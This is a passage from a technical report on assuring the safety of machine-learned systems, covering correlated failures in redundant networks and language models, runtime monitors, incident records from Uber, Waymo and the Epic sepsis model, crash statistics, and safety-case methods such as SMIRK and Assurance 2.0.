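Two networks that each fail once in 1,000 demands fail together once in a million if their failures are independent. Now suppose that one sign in 100 is half hidden, and that each network independently has a 10% chance of missing such a sign and never misses any other. Each network still fails once in 1,000 demands. But both miss a half-hidden sign with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, so they fail together once in 10,000 demands. The squared mean of the failure probability across signs contributes 0.000001 to this result, and the variance contributes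 0.000099. The networks share only 10% of their failures, but they fail together 100 times as often as the independent calculation predicts.

Adding networks can raise the failure rate on the hardest inputs. If 60% of networks fail on a certain kind of sign, a majority vote of three fails on it 65% of the time.

Testers can measure joint failures directly, but this takes as long as testing a single system to the same level of reliability. To support a rate of one joint failure per million demands, they would need to run three million demands without one. Butler and Finelli therefore conclude in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at the reliability levels aviation needs.

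### Measurements of shared errors

The best-known experiment on this question used ordinary programs rather than neural networks. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities separately write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The programs were good, and six never failed in a million tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, when their individual failure rates predict about 126 if failures were independent. In two tests, eight programs failed at once.

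Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four programs compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gave wrong answers in borderline cases because of rounding. More than one program overlooked that three points on a straight line can form an angle of 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson found no ambiguity in the specification that would explain these faults. They cautioned that their result applied to one small program and did not mean that voting never works.

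*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with programs written by AI coding agents. Two or more of the 48 programs failed together on 429 of a million tests, whereas about 115 would be expected if failures were independent. Voting still reduced the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. If failures had been independent, the average for a group of three would have been below one.

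Individual groups also varied widely around this average. Of the 17,296 possible groups of three, 11,844 never failed, so the other 5,452 averaged about 416 failures, slightly more than a single program. A developer who happened to choose one of those 5,452 groups would, on average, have gained no reliability from paying for three programs instead of one.

Neural networks appear to share even more of their errors. *Identifying and Mitigating Model Failures through Few-shot CLIP-aided Diffusion Generation* (2023) measured the overlap between the failures of 40 image models by dividing the number of images on which models failed together by the number on which any of them failed. The overlap was typically above 80% for models of the same type and above 40% across all 40. If two channels that each fail once in 1,000 demands had a 40% overlap, they would fail together about once in 1,750 demands.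 The 10% in the earlier example would then be too low. However, an overlap measured on one set of images may not hold for rare failures on the road.

Using different architectures offers limited protection. *Beyond accuracy* (2020) found that image networks from different families made very similar errors. *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021) suggests that this happens because flexible networks trained on the same images learn the same shortcuts. Training the same architecture on a very different set of images reduced shared errors more than training a different architecture on the same images. A developer who can vary only one of the two should therefore probably vary the data.

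Language models also share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models, which developers would naturally choose for a vote, tend to share more of their errors. Two models from different companies gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although no public statement links them. Buying from two suppliers is therefore not enough to ensure diversity.

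In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of legal questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5% correctly. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but majority voting could not identify which one. When models were wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average.

None of these studies measured the joint failure rate of a safety system in service, but their results make independent failures a poor default assumption. A developer who wants credit for diversity has to measure joint failures on the task itself.

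### Monitors for unfamiliar inputs

A network is most likely to fail on inputs unlike those in its training data, so a monitor can try to recognise such inputs and warn the rest of the system. The simplest monitors measure the surroundings. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) proposes one for a self-parking car. It measures light, rain, fog and speed, and combines these measurements with evidence about the network and its data to estimate how reliable the car's obstacle detector is at that moment.

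Choosing the limits is difficult. In one example, an algorithm learns them from simulations, and some of the rules make little sense. In certain light and weather, the rules exclude a car travelling at 50 km/h, but at 60 km/h one rule excludes it and another accepts it. Engineers need to review such rules before using them in a car.

Weather sensors can't detect a redesigned stop sign. A more general monitor measures how far the network's internal values for each image are from those for the training images, and raises a warning if the distance exceeds a threshold. The network's confidence score is a less reliable guide because, as ISO/IEC TR 5469 notes, classifiers often give wrong answers with high confidence.

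Developers can measure such a monitor's false alarms by running it on ordinary images. Its detection rate, the share of unfamiliar inputs it flags, is harder to establish. Unfamiliar inputs include anything outside the intended conditions, even things nobody has thought of, and nobody knows how often each will occur. Tests can show that one monitor does better than another on a chosen set of images, but they can't establish what share of unfamiliar inputs either will flag in service. Kläs and colleagues leave these monitors out of their failure calculation because nobody can assemble a representative sample of unfamiliar inputs, but they still recommend the monitors as a last line of defence.

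A monitor's measured detection rate can depend heavily on the choice of test images. Suppose a monitor flags 95% of snow-covered signs and 40% of redesigned ones. A test set with equal numbers of each gives a detection rate of 67.5%. If redesigned signs are the more common problem on the road, the true rate is closer to 40%. The monitor could also miss every sign of a third kind that the test set left out.

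The argument is weaker for kinds of input that developers can list. They can measure the detection rate for each kind and use the lowest, or weight the rates by how often each kind occurs. Kläs and colleagues do count the satellite positioning check, which works on this principle because a car leaving Germany is a clearly defined condition. For kinds of input that aren't listed, the cautious assumption is still a detection rate of zero.

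A monitor that detects most unfamiliar signs can still raise too many false alarms. If 0.05% of signs are unfamiliar, as in the earlier stop-sign calculation, then 100,000 signs include 50 unfamiliar ones. A monitor that flags 90% of unfamiliar signs and 1% of ordinary ones would flag 45 of those 50 and about 1,000 ordinary signs, so roughly 96% of its warnings would be false. This may be tolerable if the car only slows down a little at each warning, but if it brakes hard, the monitor could cause more collisions than it prevents.

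### FAME, a monitor for implausible outputs

Other monitors check the network's outputs for contradictions instead of looking for unfamiliar inputs. Yang and Wang (2025), in *Taming Silent Failures*, tested one called FAME on a network that detects pedestrians in a driving simulator. Engineers write a safety rule as a formula, and a tool turns it into a small program that checks the rule as the car drives. The test rule required the network's confidence score for a pedestrian within 30 metres to stay above 0.8 in at least 90% of frames. In one case, glare blinded the camera and the network lost a nearby pedestrian for 12 frames. The monitor raised an alarm because a tracked pedestrian had vanished without leaving the area.

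The simulated drives included 100 ordinary scenarios and 100 with rain, fog, glare or partly hidden pedestrians:

| Scenarios | Result | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 ordinary | No false alarms | 0% to 3.6% of scenarios |
| 100 difficult | 29 of 31 network failures detected | 79% to 99% of failures |

At the upper limit of 3.6%, false alarms would make a car that met 50 ordinary situations a day brake needlessly almost twice a day. Yang and Wang do not report how often the monitor raised a false alarm in the 69 difficult scenarios that the network handled correctly, where fog and glare would make false alarms more likely.

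The 93.5% detection rate needs similar caution because it depends on which failures the simulator produced, a problem Kläs and colleagues describe for unfamiliar inputs. In both missed cases, the network confidently classified a pedestrian as something else, such as a statue, and the rule didn't cover such errors. If the difficult scenarios had included ten more of these failures and the monitor had missed them all, its detection rate would have been 71%.

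To close this gap, Yang and Wang propose a rule that forbids the network from classifying a real pedestrian as a statue. The rule works in a simulator, where each object's identity is known. On the road, a monitor would have to identify the pedestrian itself, which is the task the network failed at. A half-hidden stop sign that the network never detects poses the same problem, because the monitor has no earlier detection to compare with. Catching either error requires another source of information, such as a different sensor or a map.

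## What have systems in service shown?

Accident investigations and recall filings show which faults got past the safeguards in real products. In the best-documented road cases, at least part of the problem was in the software around the network. Fleet crash statistics measure the combined harm from all remaining faults, and so far they support strong claims about injuries but not deaths.

### The death in Tempe

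On 18 March 2018 an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a dry, lit road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its full account in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). *Plenty of blame for pedestrian fatality involving experimental autonomous vehicle*, in Bus & Motorcoach News, quotes the NTSB's central finding that the system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, about 100 metres away, but never correctly classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path.

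The classifier kept changing its label for the woman, a weakness in perception that other software made much worse. According to *Blind Spot*, the system reset its tracking each time the label changed, so it did not detect that she was moving into the car's path. Smart Cities Dive reports that the system also made no allowance for people crossing away from a crosswalk. That fault came from the requirements, so better photographs of pedestrians would not have removed it.

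The system recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, when the car was doing 40 mph and had about 21 metres left. Braking immediately at 7 metres per second squared, which is hard but possible on a dry road, would have cut the impact speed to roughly 10 mph. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* explains that the car did not brake immediately because Uber had programmed a one-second pause before any emergency response, to avoid braking for false alarms. KQED reported that Uber had also disabled the Volvo's built-in emergency braking.

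The operator, the only remaining safeguard, was watching a video on a phone. Fortune (2019) reports that Uber had cut from two operators per car to one less than five months earlier, and that the test unit had no separate safety division or formal safety plan. Uber later told investigators that its revised software would have identified Herzberg and started braking more than four seconds before the impact. Replaying one known crash is a weak test of new software, but the result suggests the faults were correctable.

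### Gates, chains and school buses

Waymo's first case is harder to diagnose. Between December 2022 and December 2024, its driverless cars had 16 collisions with gates, chains and similar barriers, none of which injured anyone. In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), filed with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), Waymo attributes them to how its automated driving system (ADS) detected the object "or how the Waymo ADS responded to the detection". The entry for the cause reads "not reported". The public record doesn't show whether a network failed to detect the barriers or a planner failed to respond once they were detected, and these faults need different remedies. Either way, testing before release had not removed the fault. Waymo had already identified these collisions as an area for improvement when NHTSA began its inquiry in May 2024, and it finished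 updating the fleet that December.

The school-bus fault has a clearer origin. Drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or extending its stop arm. Waymo's cars also have a feature that keeps them from blocking priority vehicles, including buses. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), this feature conflicted with the duty to stop only after the software release of 20 August 2025, which changed how the system predicts other road users' intentions. With the new predictions, the system sometimes calculated that a stopped Waymo car was in the bus's way and drove the car past the flashing lights.

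Waymo did not state whether the changed prediction method was a neural network, but the fix was to the decision software, which now prioritizes staying stopped for a school bus over keeping out of its way. An update to one component therefore exposed a bad rule in another, and the checks before release missed the combination.

Waymo's monitoring detected the first known event on 22 September. When NHTSA opened its own investigation, it gave as the reason a media report about a car in Atlanta on the same date. By 17 November Waymo had updated all 3,067 affected vehicles, but the violations continued.

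NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reconstructs an incident in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026. The car stopped for the bus and sent a query to a remote worker in Michigan about whether it was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past. The human safeguard failed after the software had correctly stopped the car. Five other vehicles also passed the same bus.

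In November 2026 the regulator opened a review of whether the 2025 remedy had worked. *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that most of the incidents came after Waymo said the remedy was fully deployed. Schools had recorded 19 violations in Austin and six in Atlanta. Waymo says it has received no school-bus citation since March (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, 2026). That is mildly reassuring, but schools were closed for part of that period, and unrecorded violations don't lead to citations.

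### Floods and closed freeway lanes

Two further faults came to light in 2026. On 20 April an empty Waymo car on a 40 mph road detected flood water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and kept going. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes the defect as slowing but not stopping on faster roads. Since the system had detected the water, the fault lay in its response. The same day, Waymo started keeping its cars off faster roads when and where flooding was likely. It recalled 3,791 vehicles while it developed a permanent fix.

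The second fault has been harder to fix. Waymo began offering freeway rides in November 2025, according to TNW's *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones*. On 18 May 2026, seven of its cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes closed for construction. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the system may have failed to recognise the construction zone or given too much priority to avoiding other hazards. The first would be a perception fault and the second a decision fault, and Waymo changed both parts of the software. It resumed freeway driving on 25 June.

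The remedy did not hold, and validation of the repair failed to catch this. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) counts eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and another three on 9 November, all without collisions or injuries. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that California banned the cars from its freeways from 11 November, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety" despite the earlier corrections. Waymo has since stopped freeway driving everywhere and recalled 4,488 vehicles, but it does not yet have a final fix.

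### The Epic sepsis model

A failure in a hospital's prediction model can be harder to notice than a car in a closed lane, because doctors see sick patients with or without the model. Hundreds of US hospitals used a model from the software company Epic to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It was a regression model, much simpler than a neural network, but it also learned its weights from data on past patients.

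*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) checked the model's scores for 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. At the alert threshold the hospital used, the model missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases (67%), although it raised alerts in 18% of all stays. Sepsis developed in only about one in eight of the stays with alerts. The model flagged only 183 sepsis patients who had not already received timely antibiotics.

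Epic had reported an area under the curve of 0.76 to 0.83, but Wong and colleagues measured 0.63. The area under the curve is the probability that a patient who develops sepsis gets a higher score than one who doesn't, so guessing would give 0.5. Nothing suggests that the program computed the scores wrongly, so the fault was in the learned model or in its fit to these patients. Possible causes include training data from other hospitals and a different definition of when sepsis begins, but the study does not isolate the cause. Hospitals had adopted the proprietary model without the safeguard of independent tests on their own patients.

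### What Waymo's crash record can support

Waymo publishes a regularly updated comparison between its crash rates and those of human drivers. The latest covers 271.3 million miles without a human driver, up to June 2026, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It counts crashes regardless of who was at fault:

| Type of crash | Human benchmark, per million miles | Waymo, per million miles | Reduction, with 95% interval |
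| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any reported injury | 3.77 | 0.67 | 82% (79% to 85%) |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 1.61 | 0.29 | 82% (77% to 85%) |
| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 0.01 | 95% (85% to 99%) |

The published figures imply about 183, 80 and 3 Waymo crashes respectively. The intervals here assume that the crashes are independent events and that the human benchmark is exact, so they understate the uncertainty. Even so, chance cannot explain differences this large.

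The human benchmark is the more doubtful part of the comparison. It is based on police-reported crashes of passenger vehicles, adjusted upward for unreported injury crashes and weighted towards the streets where Waymo drives most. The benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 2.49 in Los Angeles. Waymo's own rates are much closer, at 0.67 in San Francisco and 0.86 in Los Angeles. Its reduction is therefore 90% in San Francisco and 65% in Los Angeles mainly because the human rates differ.

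An outside study also found fewer crashes, but the reduction was smaller and covered a broader class of crashes. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, found that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes than human drivers, counting crashes that people would normally report to the police. The study used 50 million Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024, according to CBT News. In IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president called the cars safer "on a limited scale". The institute wants better federal monitoring of automated vehicles. AutoGuide's *Waymo Robotaxis Crash 68% Less Than Humans. Just Not in Texas* reports that the reduction was only 35% in San Francisco, and that Waymo's crash rate in Austin was 4% higher than that of human drivers, partly because the sample there was small.

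Quartz (2026) reports another criticism, that the cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance. Waymo's benchmark also leaves out freeways, so the comparison provides no evidence about the construction-zone fault. Waymo reported no collisions from the school-bus fault, so a fleet can repeatedly pass stopped school buses and still have far fewer serious crashes than human drivers.

### Why deaths take so much longer

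Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated in *Driving to Safety* that a fleet of self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death, the figure derived earlier from the binomial bound, to show that it causes no more deaths per mile than human drivers. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

The required distance grows as the event becomes rarer. With Waymo's human benchmarks, the same calculation requires only 0.8 million miles without an injury crash, or 14 million without a serious one. The test for deaths requires hundreds of times more miles than the injury test. Waymo's 271.3 million miles would fall just short of that even if nobody had died in any crash, and a single fatal crash would raise the requirement to about 435 million. Measuring the death rate to within 20%, rather than only showing that it is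 no worse than the human rate, would take 8.8 billion miles.

Waymo has had about three serious crashes where the benchmark predicts 58. This is reasonable evidence that its cars also cause fewer deaths if the same kinds of crash cause both serious injuries and deaths, but it is unreliable if fatal crashes come from a separate, rare fault. Cars could pass through thousands of construction zones without injuring anyone before one enters a zone at freeway speed and kills several workers.

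### Updates and shared faults

The 271.3 million miles were also driven by many versions of the software. Quartz reported a total of over 220 million miles in March 2026, so the fleet drove roughly 50 million in the following three months. The release with the school-bus fault was in wide use for about seven weeks. At the 2026 pace, a release would cover about 27 million miles in that time. That is enough to test its injury rate, and even its rate of serious crashes, but only a tenth of the mileage needed to support a claim about deaths.

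To count older miles towards a new version, the developer has to show that the new version is no worse. In the conservative Bayesian calculation described earlier, a developer who was only 80% sure of this had to drive more new miles than the original claim had needed. The August 2025 release shows that such doubt is realistic. Older miles are still useful, because injury rates that stayed low through dozens of releases would be evidence that the company's updates seldom make the system much worse.

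A shared network also makes failures cluster. The seven Waymo cars that drove between the cones in May had the same software, and any other car with that version might have done the same in their place, whereas seven human drivers who make the same mistake on one day have usually made it independently. The cars' errors therefore provide less information about the failure rate than seven independent errors would, just as successive frames of one stop sign provide less information than independent images. An unfamiliar kind of road closure could cause dozens of failures in a week after years without any, and intervals that assume independent crashes don't allow for this.

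The best reply is that one update can fix a shared fault across a whole fleet. Nobody can retrain every human driver who passes a school bus, but Waymo updated its whole fleet 56 days after the first known event. This advantage grows with the size of the fleet, because rare faults show up sooner when more cars are on the road.

But it depends on someone noticing the fault and on the correction working. Two years passed between the first collision with a gate or chain and the last update. Incidents continued after the school-bus and construction-zone remedies, though some of the later school-bus incidents may have had other causes, such as the remote worker's wrong answer. The school-bus fault had reached the fleet through an update. Restricting where the cars may drive has been the more dependable first response, because it can work before anyone understands the fault. Waymo imposed its flood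 restrictions on the day of the incident, and a car that stays off freeways cannot enter a closed freeway lane.

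## Does a safety case justify confidence in the whole?

An assessor deciding whether to approve a car may receive process records, test results, proofs and field data, none of which is sufficient alone. A safety case connects this evidence in a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Holloway (2016) trace the approach to a British committee of the 1970s, which had observed that prescribing specific safety measures encouraged companies to comply without thinking. Britain therefore began requiring operators to assess their own risks and justify their own controls.

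### A short safety case for a pedestrian detector

Suppose a car brakes when a neural network detects a pedestrian in its path. Its safety case starts with a *claim*, such as "in daylight on city streets, the car fails to brake for fewer than one pedestrian in 1,000". The *argument* explains why some smaller claims, if true, make this one true. *Evidence* supports the smaller claims. An *assumption* is a statement that the developers accept without giving evidence for it here, such as that the brakes work. *Counter-evidence* suggests that a claim is false. In this invented example, each kind of evidence leaves a gap:

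| Smaller claim | Evidence | Remaining gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The image labels are correct | Process record: a second team relabelled 2,000 images and found four errors | Both teams may have overlooked the same pedestrians |
| The network misses fewer than one pedestrian in 1,000 | Test: 3,000 encounters without a miss | The testers worked in summer, so nobody wore a winter coat |
| The car brakes whenever the network reports a pedestrian within stopping distance | Proof about the braking program | Pedestrians that the network does not report |
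| The driver gets a warning when the lens is dirty | Monitor: it flagged 96% of test images taken through a dirty lens | Other causes of poor images, such as low sun |

Suppose a test driver reports that the car did not brake for a man behind a large umbrella. The 3,000 successes do not cancel this counter-evidence. The developers have to find out how common umbrellas are and how often the network misses people carrying them. They may then have to retrain the network or exclude rain from the claim.

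The main claim would not follow even if all four smaller claims were true, because nothing in the table shows that the car runs the tested version of the network. Converting the network to run on the car's computer can change the network's answers.

Burton expects that measured failure rates alone will usually not be enough, and asks for further evidence about particular weaknesses and how well run-time measures catch errors. He adds that for many applications a convincing argument may be impossible unless developers narrow the conditions of use or let the function switch itself off more often.

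### SMIRK, a complete example

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a full safety case for the learned part of a pedestrian emergency-braking system. The system, SMIRK, is a demonstration that runs only in a driving simulator, and its developers say nobody should ever use it in a real vehicle. A radar reports any object the car would hit within four seconds, and a network checks the camera image for a pedestrian. A second network, the anomaly detector, then rejects objects that do not resemble the training data.

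The operational design domain (ODD) is deliberately minimal. The car drives at up to 70 km/h on a single-lane country road in clear daylight, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who moves in a straight line. Even so, the safety case needed all 34 documents and other items that the AMLAS method prescribes.

The requirements address two hazards: missing a pedestrian, and braking for something else. The developers trained the network on three simulated adults. The final test used a woman in business clothes, a child and a male road worker, none of whom had appeared in training:

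| Requirement | Limit | Network alone | With anomaly detector |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct detections within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Missed pedestrians within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per 100 images within 80 m | At most 0.1 | 0.21 | 0.015 |
| Five-frame sequences with two or more misses, within 80 m | At most 1% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The network alone produced too many false detections. Adding the anomaly detector solved that problem but raised the number of misses within 50 metres from 165 to 2,927, although the overall averages still met their limits. Most of the additional misses involved the road worker. Over all distances, the number of images in which the system missed him rose from 54 to 2,600, probably because his work clothes look unlike anything in the training data. Road workers belong to the ODD, so the anomaly detector was rejecting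 people whom the car must brake for.

In the last row of the table, the written requirement allows two or more misses in up to 1% of sequences, but the test report applies a limit of 3%. The result of 2.3% therefore passes the test but violates the requirement. Borg and colleagues nevertheless conclude that SMIRK met all its requirements.

They also ran 25 simulated encounters with pedestrians. The car started braking at the first opportunity in every one, but still hit the pedestrian in two. In one of these, the pedestrian ran towards the car from 20 metres away, and the car's speed fell only from 16 to 15.99 metres per second. Immediate braking at 7 metres per second squared would have reduced it to about 6, so the brakes, the timing or the simulation probably needs explaining. Both runs count as passes because the test required only that the car start to brake.

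Borg and colleagues declare many limits. The simulated scenes hardly vary apart from moving clouds, and all pedestrians have the same radar signature. The anomaly detector is so unreliable at close range that they switch it off within 10 metres. With the detector running, the system found only 78% of pedestrians who were partly outside the picture.

### Confidence in the argument and the failure rate it claims

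A failure probability describes how often the car will miss a pedestrian, and confidence in it is how likely the argument for that figure is to be right. The 95% confidence from a statistical test accounts only for chance variation in the sample, so an assessor who doubts that the sample was representative should have less than 95% confidence in the claim.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, combine the two quantities in one formula:

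R = P · R₁ + (1 − P) · R₂

Here P is the confidence that the argument is correct, R₁ is the risk if it is, and R₂ is the risk if it is not. R₂ is the weak point of the calculation because it is usually a guess. Suppose the safety case claims one miss in 1,000 encounters, the assessor is 95% confident in it, and the car would miss one pedestrian in 20 if the argument were wrong. The combined probability of a miss is then about 0.0035, more than three times the claimed figure. Lowering the claim to one miss in 10,000 reduces the result only to 0.0026. Raising confidence to 99% instead reduces it to 0.0015. So past a certain point, developers gain more by removing doubts about the argument than by claiming a lower failure rate.

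### Assurance 2.0 and the search for defeaters

*Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) proposed a stricter way to build safety cases. Each step should be deductive wherever possible, meaning that the smaller claims, if true, guarantee the larger one. In the pedestrian example, 3,000 successful encounters do not guarantee a low miss rate, so the developers would have to add claims that the encounters were representative and that the testers judged each one correctly. Every doubt then has a definite place in the argument. Any condition a step depends on, such as the list of hazards being complete, goes into a *side claim*.

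Developers also search for *defeaters*, reasons the argument might be wrong. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) distinguishes two types. A rebutting defeater challenges the claim itself, as the man with the umbrella does. An undercutting defeater challenges the link between evidence and claim, as the summer-only test does. Developers must refute each defeater, change the system or the argument, or show that the remaining doubt poses negligible risk. In SMIRK, the defeater "the anomaly detector may reject unfamiliar pedestrians" would have given someone a reason to count the misses for each pedestrian separately.

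The method also weighs evidence by comparing its probability if the claim is true with its probability if the claim is false:

log [P(E | C) / P(E | not C)]

Evidence supports a claim to the extent that it is more likely to be seen if the claim is true than if it is false. A network that misses one pedestrian in 10,000 has a 74% chance of completing a test of 3,000 encounters without a miss, while one that misses one in 1,000 has a 5% chance. Passing is about 15 times as likely for the better network, so the result is informative. A signed record of labeller training might exist in 95% of good projects and 90% of bad ones, a ratio of only 1.06, so it should add very little confidence that a project is good.

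The final aim is an "indefeasible" argument, one that no credible new information would overturn. This seems out of reach for a network that drives on public roads, because traffic keeps producing situations that nobody considered.

In *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles*, Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues (2025), from the University of Warwick and the self-driving company Wayve, applied Assurance 2.0 to a car driven by a single end-to-end AI system. They found that the method lacked a standard way to check whether an argument was complete. They therefore divide development into three phases (requirements, verification and validation, and post-deployment) and split each phase into smaller steps. For each step they consider people, machines, methods, materials, measurement and environment, a checklist borrowed from factory quality control. This makes it harder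 to forget a whole topic, such as how testers measure distance, but people can still miss a defeater within a topic. They also list measuring confidence and handling defeaters in practice among the unsolved problems of Assurance 2.0.

Few practitioners seem to rely on Assurance 2.0 so far. According to *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), at most two of the 19 practitioners in one study named it as a way to gain confidence.

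### Attempts to calculate confidence

Bloomfield and Rushby used to recommend calculating confidence in a claim by multiplying the confidence in its parts. They now reserve this method for special cases because it always gives a low result and largely ignores how the argument works. For example, twenty independent claims at 99% each give a combined confidence of 82%, and the figure falls further with each level of the argument.

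Other researchers have proposed more elaborate calculations. Graydon and Holloway, both at NASA, examined 12 proposals and found counterexamples for nine. The other three had no worked examples that they could use to build a fair test. In one method, confidence that a system was safe depended partly on confidence that the list of hazards was complete. When they lowered confidence in the list from 99.9% to 0.01%, confidence in safety fell only from 90.0% to 86.4%. If a method averages confidence across claims, someone can raise the result by splitting a strong claim into several. Two claims at 95% and 50% average 72.5%, but splitting the stronger one into ten claims at 95% each raises the average to 90.9%.

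Bloomfield and Rushby propose a new method for handling these examples. Assessors first decide whether the argument is logically sound, and stop if any part of it is not credible. They then choose a calculation that suits the relationship between the claims. For instance, they take a weighted average of their confidence in claims about separate situations, while different kinds of evidence about the same situation can reinforce each other. Finally, they multiply the result by their confidence in the side claim. In the hazard-list example, 90% confidence in the other claims becomes 89.9% if assessors are almost certain that the list is complete, and 0.009% if they are almost certain that it is not.

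This repairs the hazard-list example, but the method still relies heavily on the assessors' judgement. Bloomfield and Rushby concede that their calculation is also not very sensitive to one weak claim among many. If 19 of 20 equally weighted claims have 99% confidence and the other has 20%, the average is 95%, so an assessor who wrongly accepts the weak claim gets a reassuring number. They answer the splitting example by arguing that people would assign lower confidence to the smaller pieces, which is reasonable but again relies on the assessors' judgement. The calculation is useful for comparing two versions of an argument or finding its weakest part, but nobody has shown that the final percentage is accurate enough to decide whether a car may go on sale.

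### Do developers write safety cases to confirm what they believe?

By the time developers write a safety case, they have often spent years on the product and want to release it. Chen and colleagues note that people sometimes write the argument to document decisions they have already made. Anyone trying to show that a system is safe can easily stop looking once the evidence seems sufficient. The SMIRK test report fits this pattern, although the 3% limit may be a clerical error.

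Independent assessment is the usual remedy. Engineers from a company that had not helped develop SMIRK's network led its verification. However, three of the paper's authors, all from organisations that had helped build the network, jointly decided that the system had met its two main safety requirements. Companies may also resist outside scrutiny. Borg and colleagues report that their industrial partners feared liability, so the project largely removed the record of who had contributed what.

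There is some evidence that review finds faults. Before testing began, reviewers from the partner organisations each read SMIRK's requirements separately and then compared their findings. They found two missing requirements: the network had to recognise pedestrians regardless of their size and regardless of their appearance. The road worker is a test of the second requirement. However, the contradictory limits still appeared in the published paper.

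The project also estimated how many problems remained by comparing the reviewers' separate findings, using a technique called capture-recapture. If one reviewer finds ten problems, another finds eight, and four are the same, the estimated total is 10 × 8 / 4 = 20. The two have found 14, which leaves about six. The estimate assumes that the reviewers work independently and that all problems are equally easy to find. If both tend to notice the same obvious problems, the estimate is too low, just as assuming independence underestimates how often two networks fail together.

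Reviewers are not very consistent either. In an experiment that Graydon and Holloway describe, 31 master's students rated steps in an argument on a five-point scale. When a student rated the same step twice, the ratings typically differed by 0.6 to one point. Experienced assessors may do better, but the experiment suggests that a single reviewer's verdict is weak evidence. The experiment did not measure whether review finds faults, and SMIRK is only one project, with no comparison group. Gleirscher and Kugele found a lack of research on how reusable designs and arguments improve claims about safety. A direct test of review would be to plant known faults in several safety cases and count how many the reviewers find, with and without a search for defeaters.

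Recording counter-evidence also lets an outside reader check whether the developers dealt with each defeater. A short list of trivial defeaters is a warning sign. The method works best when someone other than the author looks for defeaters, because the author may choose only those that are easy to refute.

Field data can correct beliefs that everyone involved shared. Nolte, Salem and colleagues argue in *What's Really Different with AI?* (2025) that evidence against a development assumption must trigger a new assessment if it means developers underestimated the risk. In severe cases, the company must be able to take the whole fleet off the road until it fixes the problem. The run-time monitor that Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance propose for a self-parking car can adjust for known conditions such as fog, but someone must still revise the safety argument when a new kind of obstacle appears.

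Developers who revise a safety case also have to identify which evidence is still valid. If SMIRK's developers retrained both networks with pictures of road workers, they could keep the description of the road and most of the hazard analysis, but they would have to repeat all the pedestrian tests.

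## Can the same methods bound faults in general-purpose models?

SMIRK's developers could describe its intended use in a few lines: a country road, clear daylight and at most one pedestrian. Nobody can do this for a general-purpose model, because it answers questions, writes programs and carries out tasks on a computer for anyone who asks. In spring 2025, 500 million people a week used ChatGPT "across every culture and context", according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

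Faults in general-purpose models often have ordinary causes, and ordinary engineering practice can prevent some of these faults. Estimating how often the remaining faults will cause harm is much harder, because the calculations in earlier sections depend on a fixed task.

### What changes without a fixed task

Many requests to a general-purpose model have no agreed correct answer, unlike the question of whether a photograph shows a stop sign. If someone asks for advice about a quarrel with their brother, two careful judges may disagree about whether a reply is harmful. Developers publish general rules of behaviour, such as OpenAI's Model Spec, but no complete specification exists, and no operational design domain (ODD) defines which conditions to test. Under ISO/IEC TR 5469, a general-purpose model in a safety function would probably belong to Class III, which has no known suitable set of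 methods.

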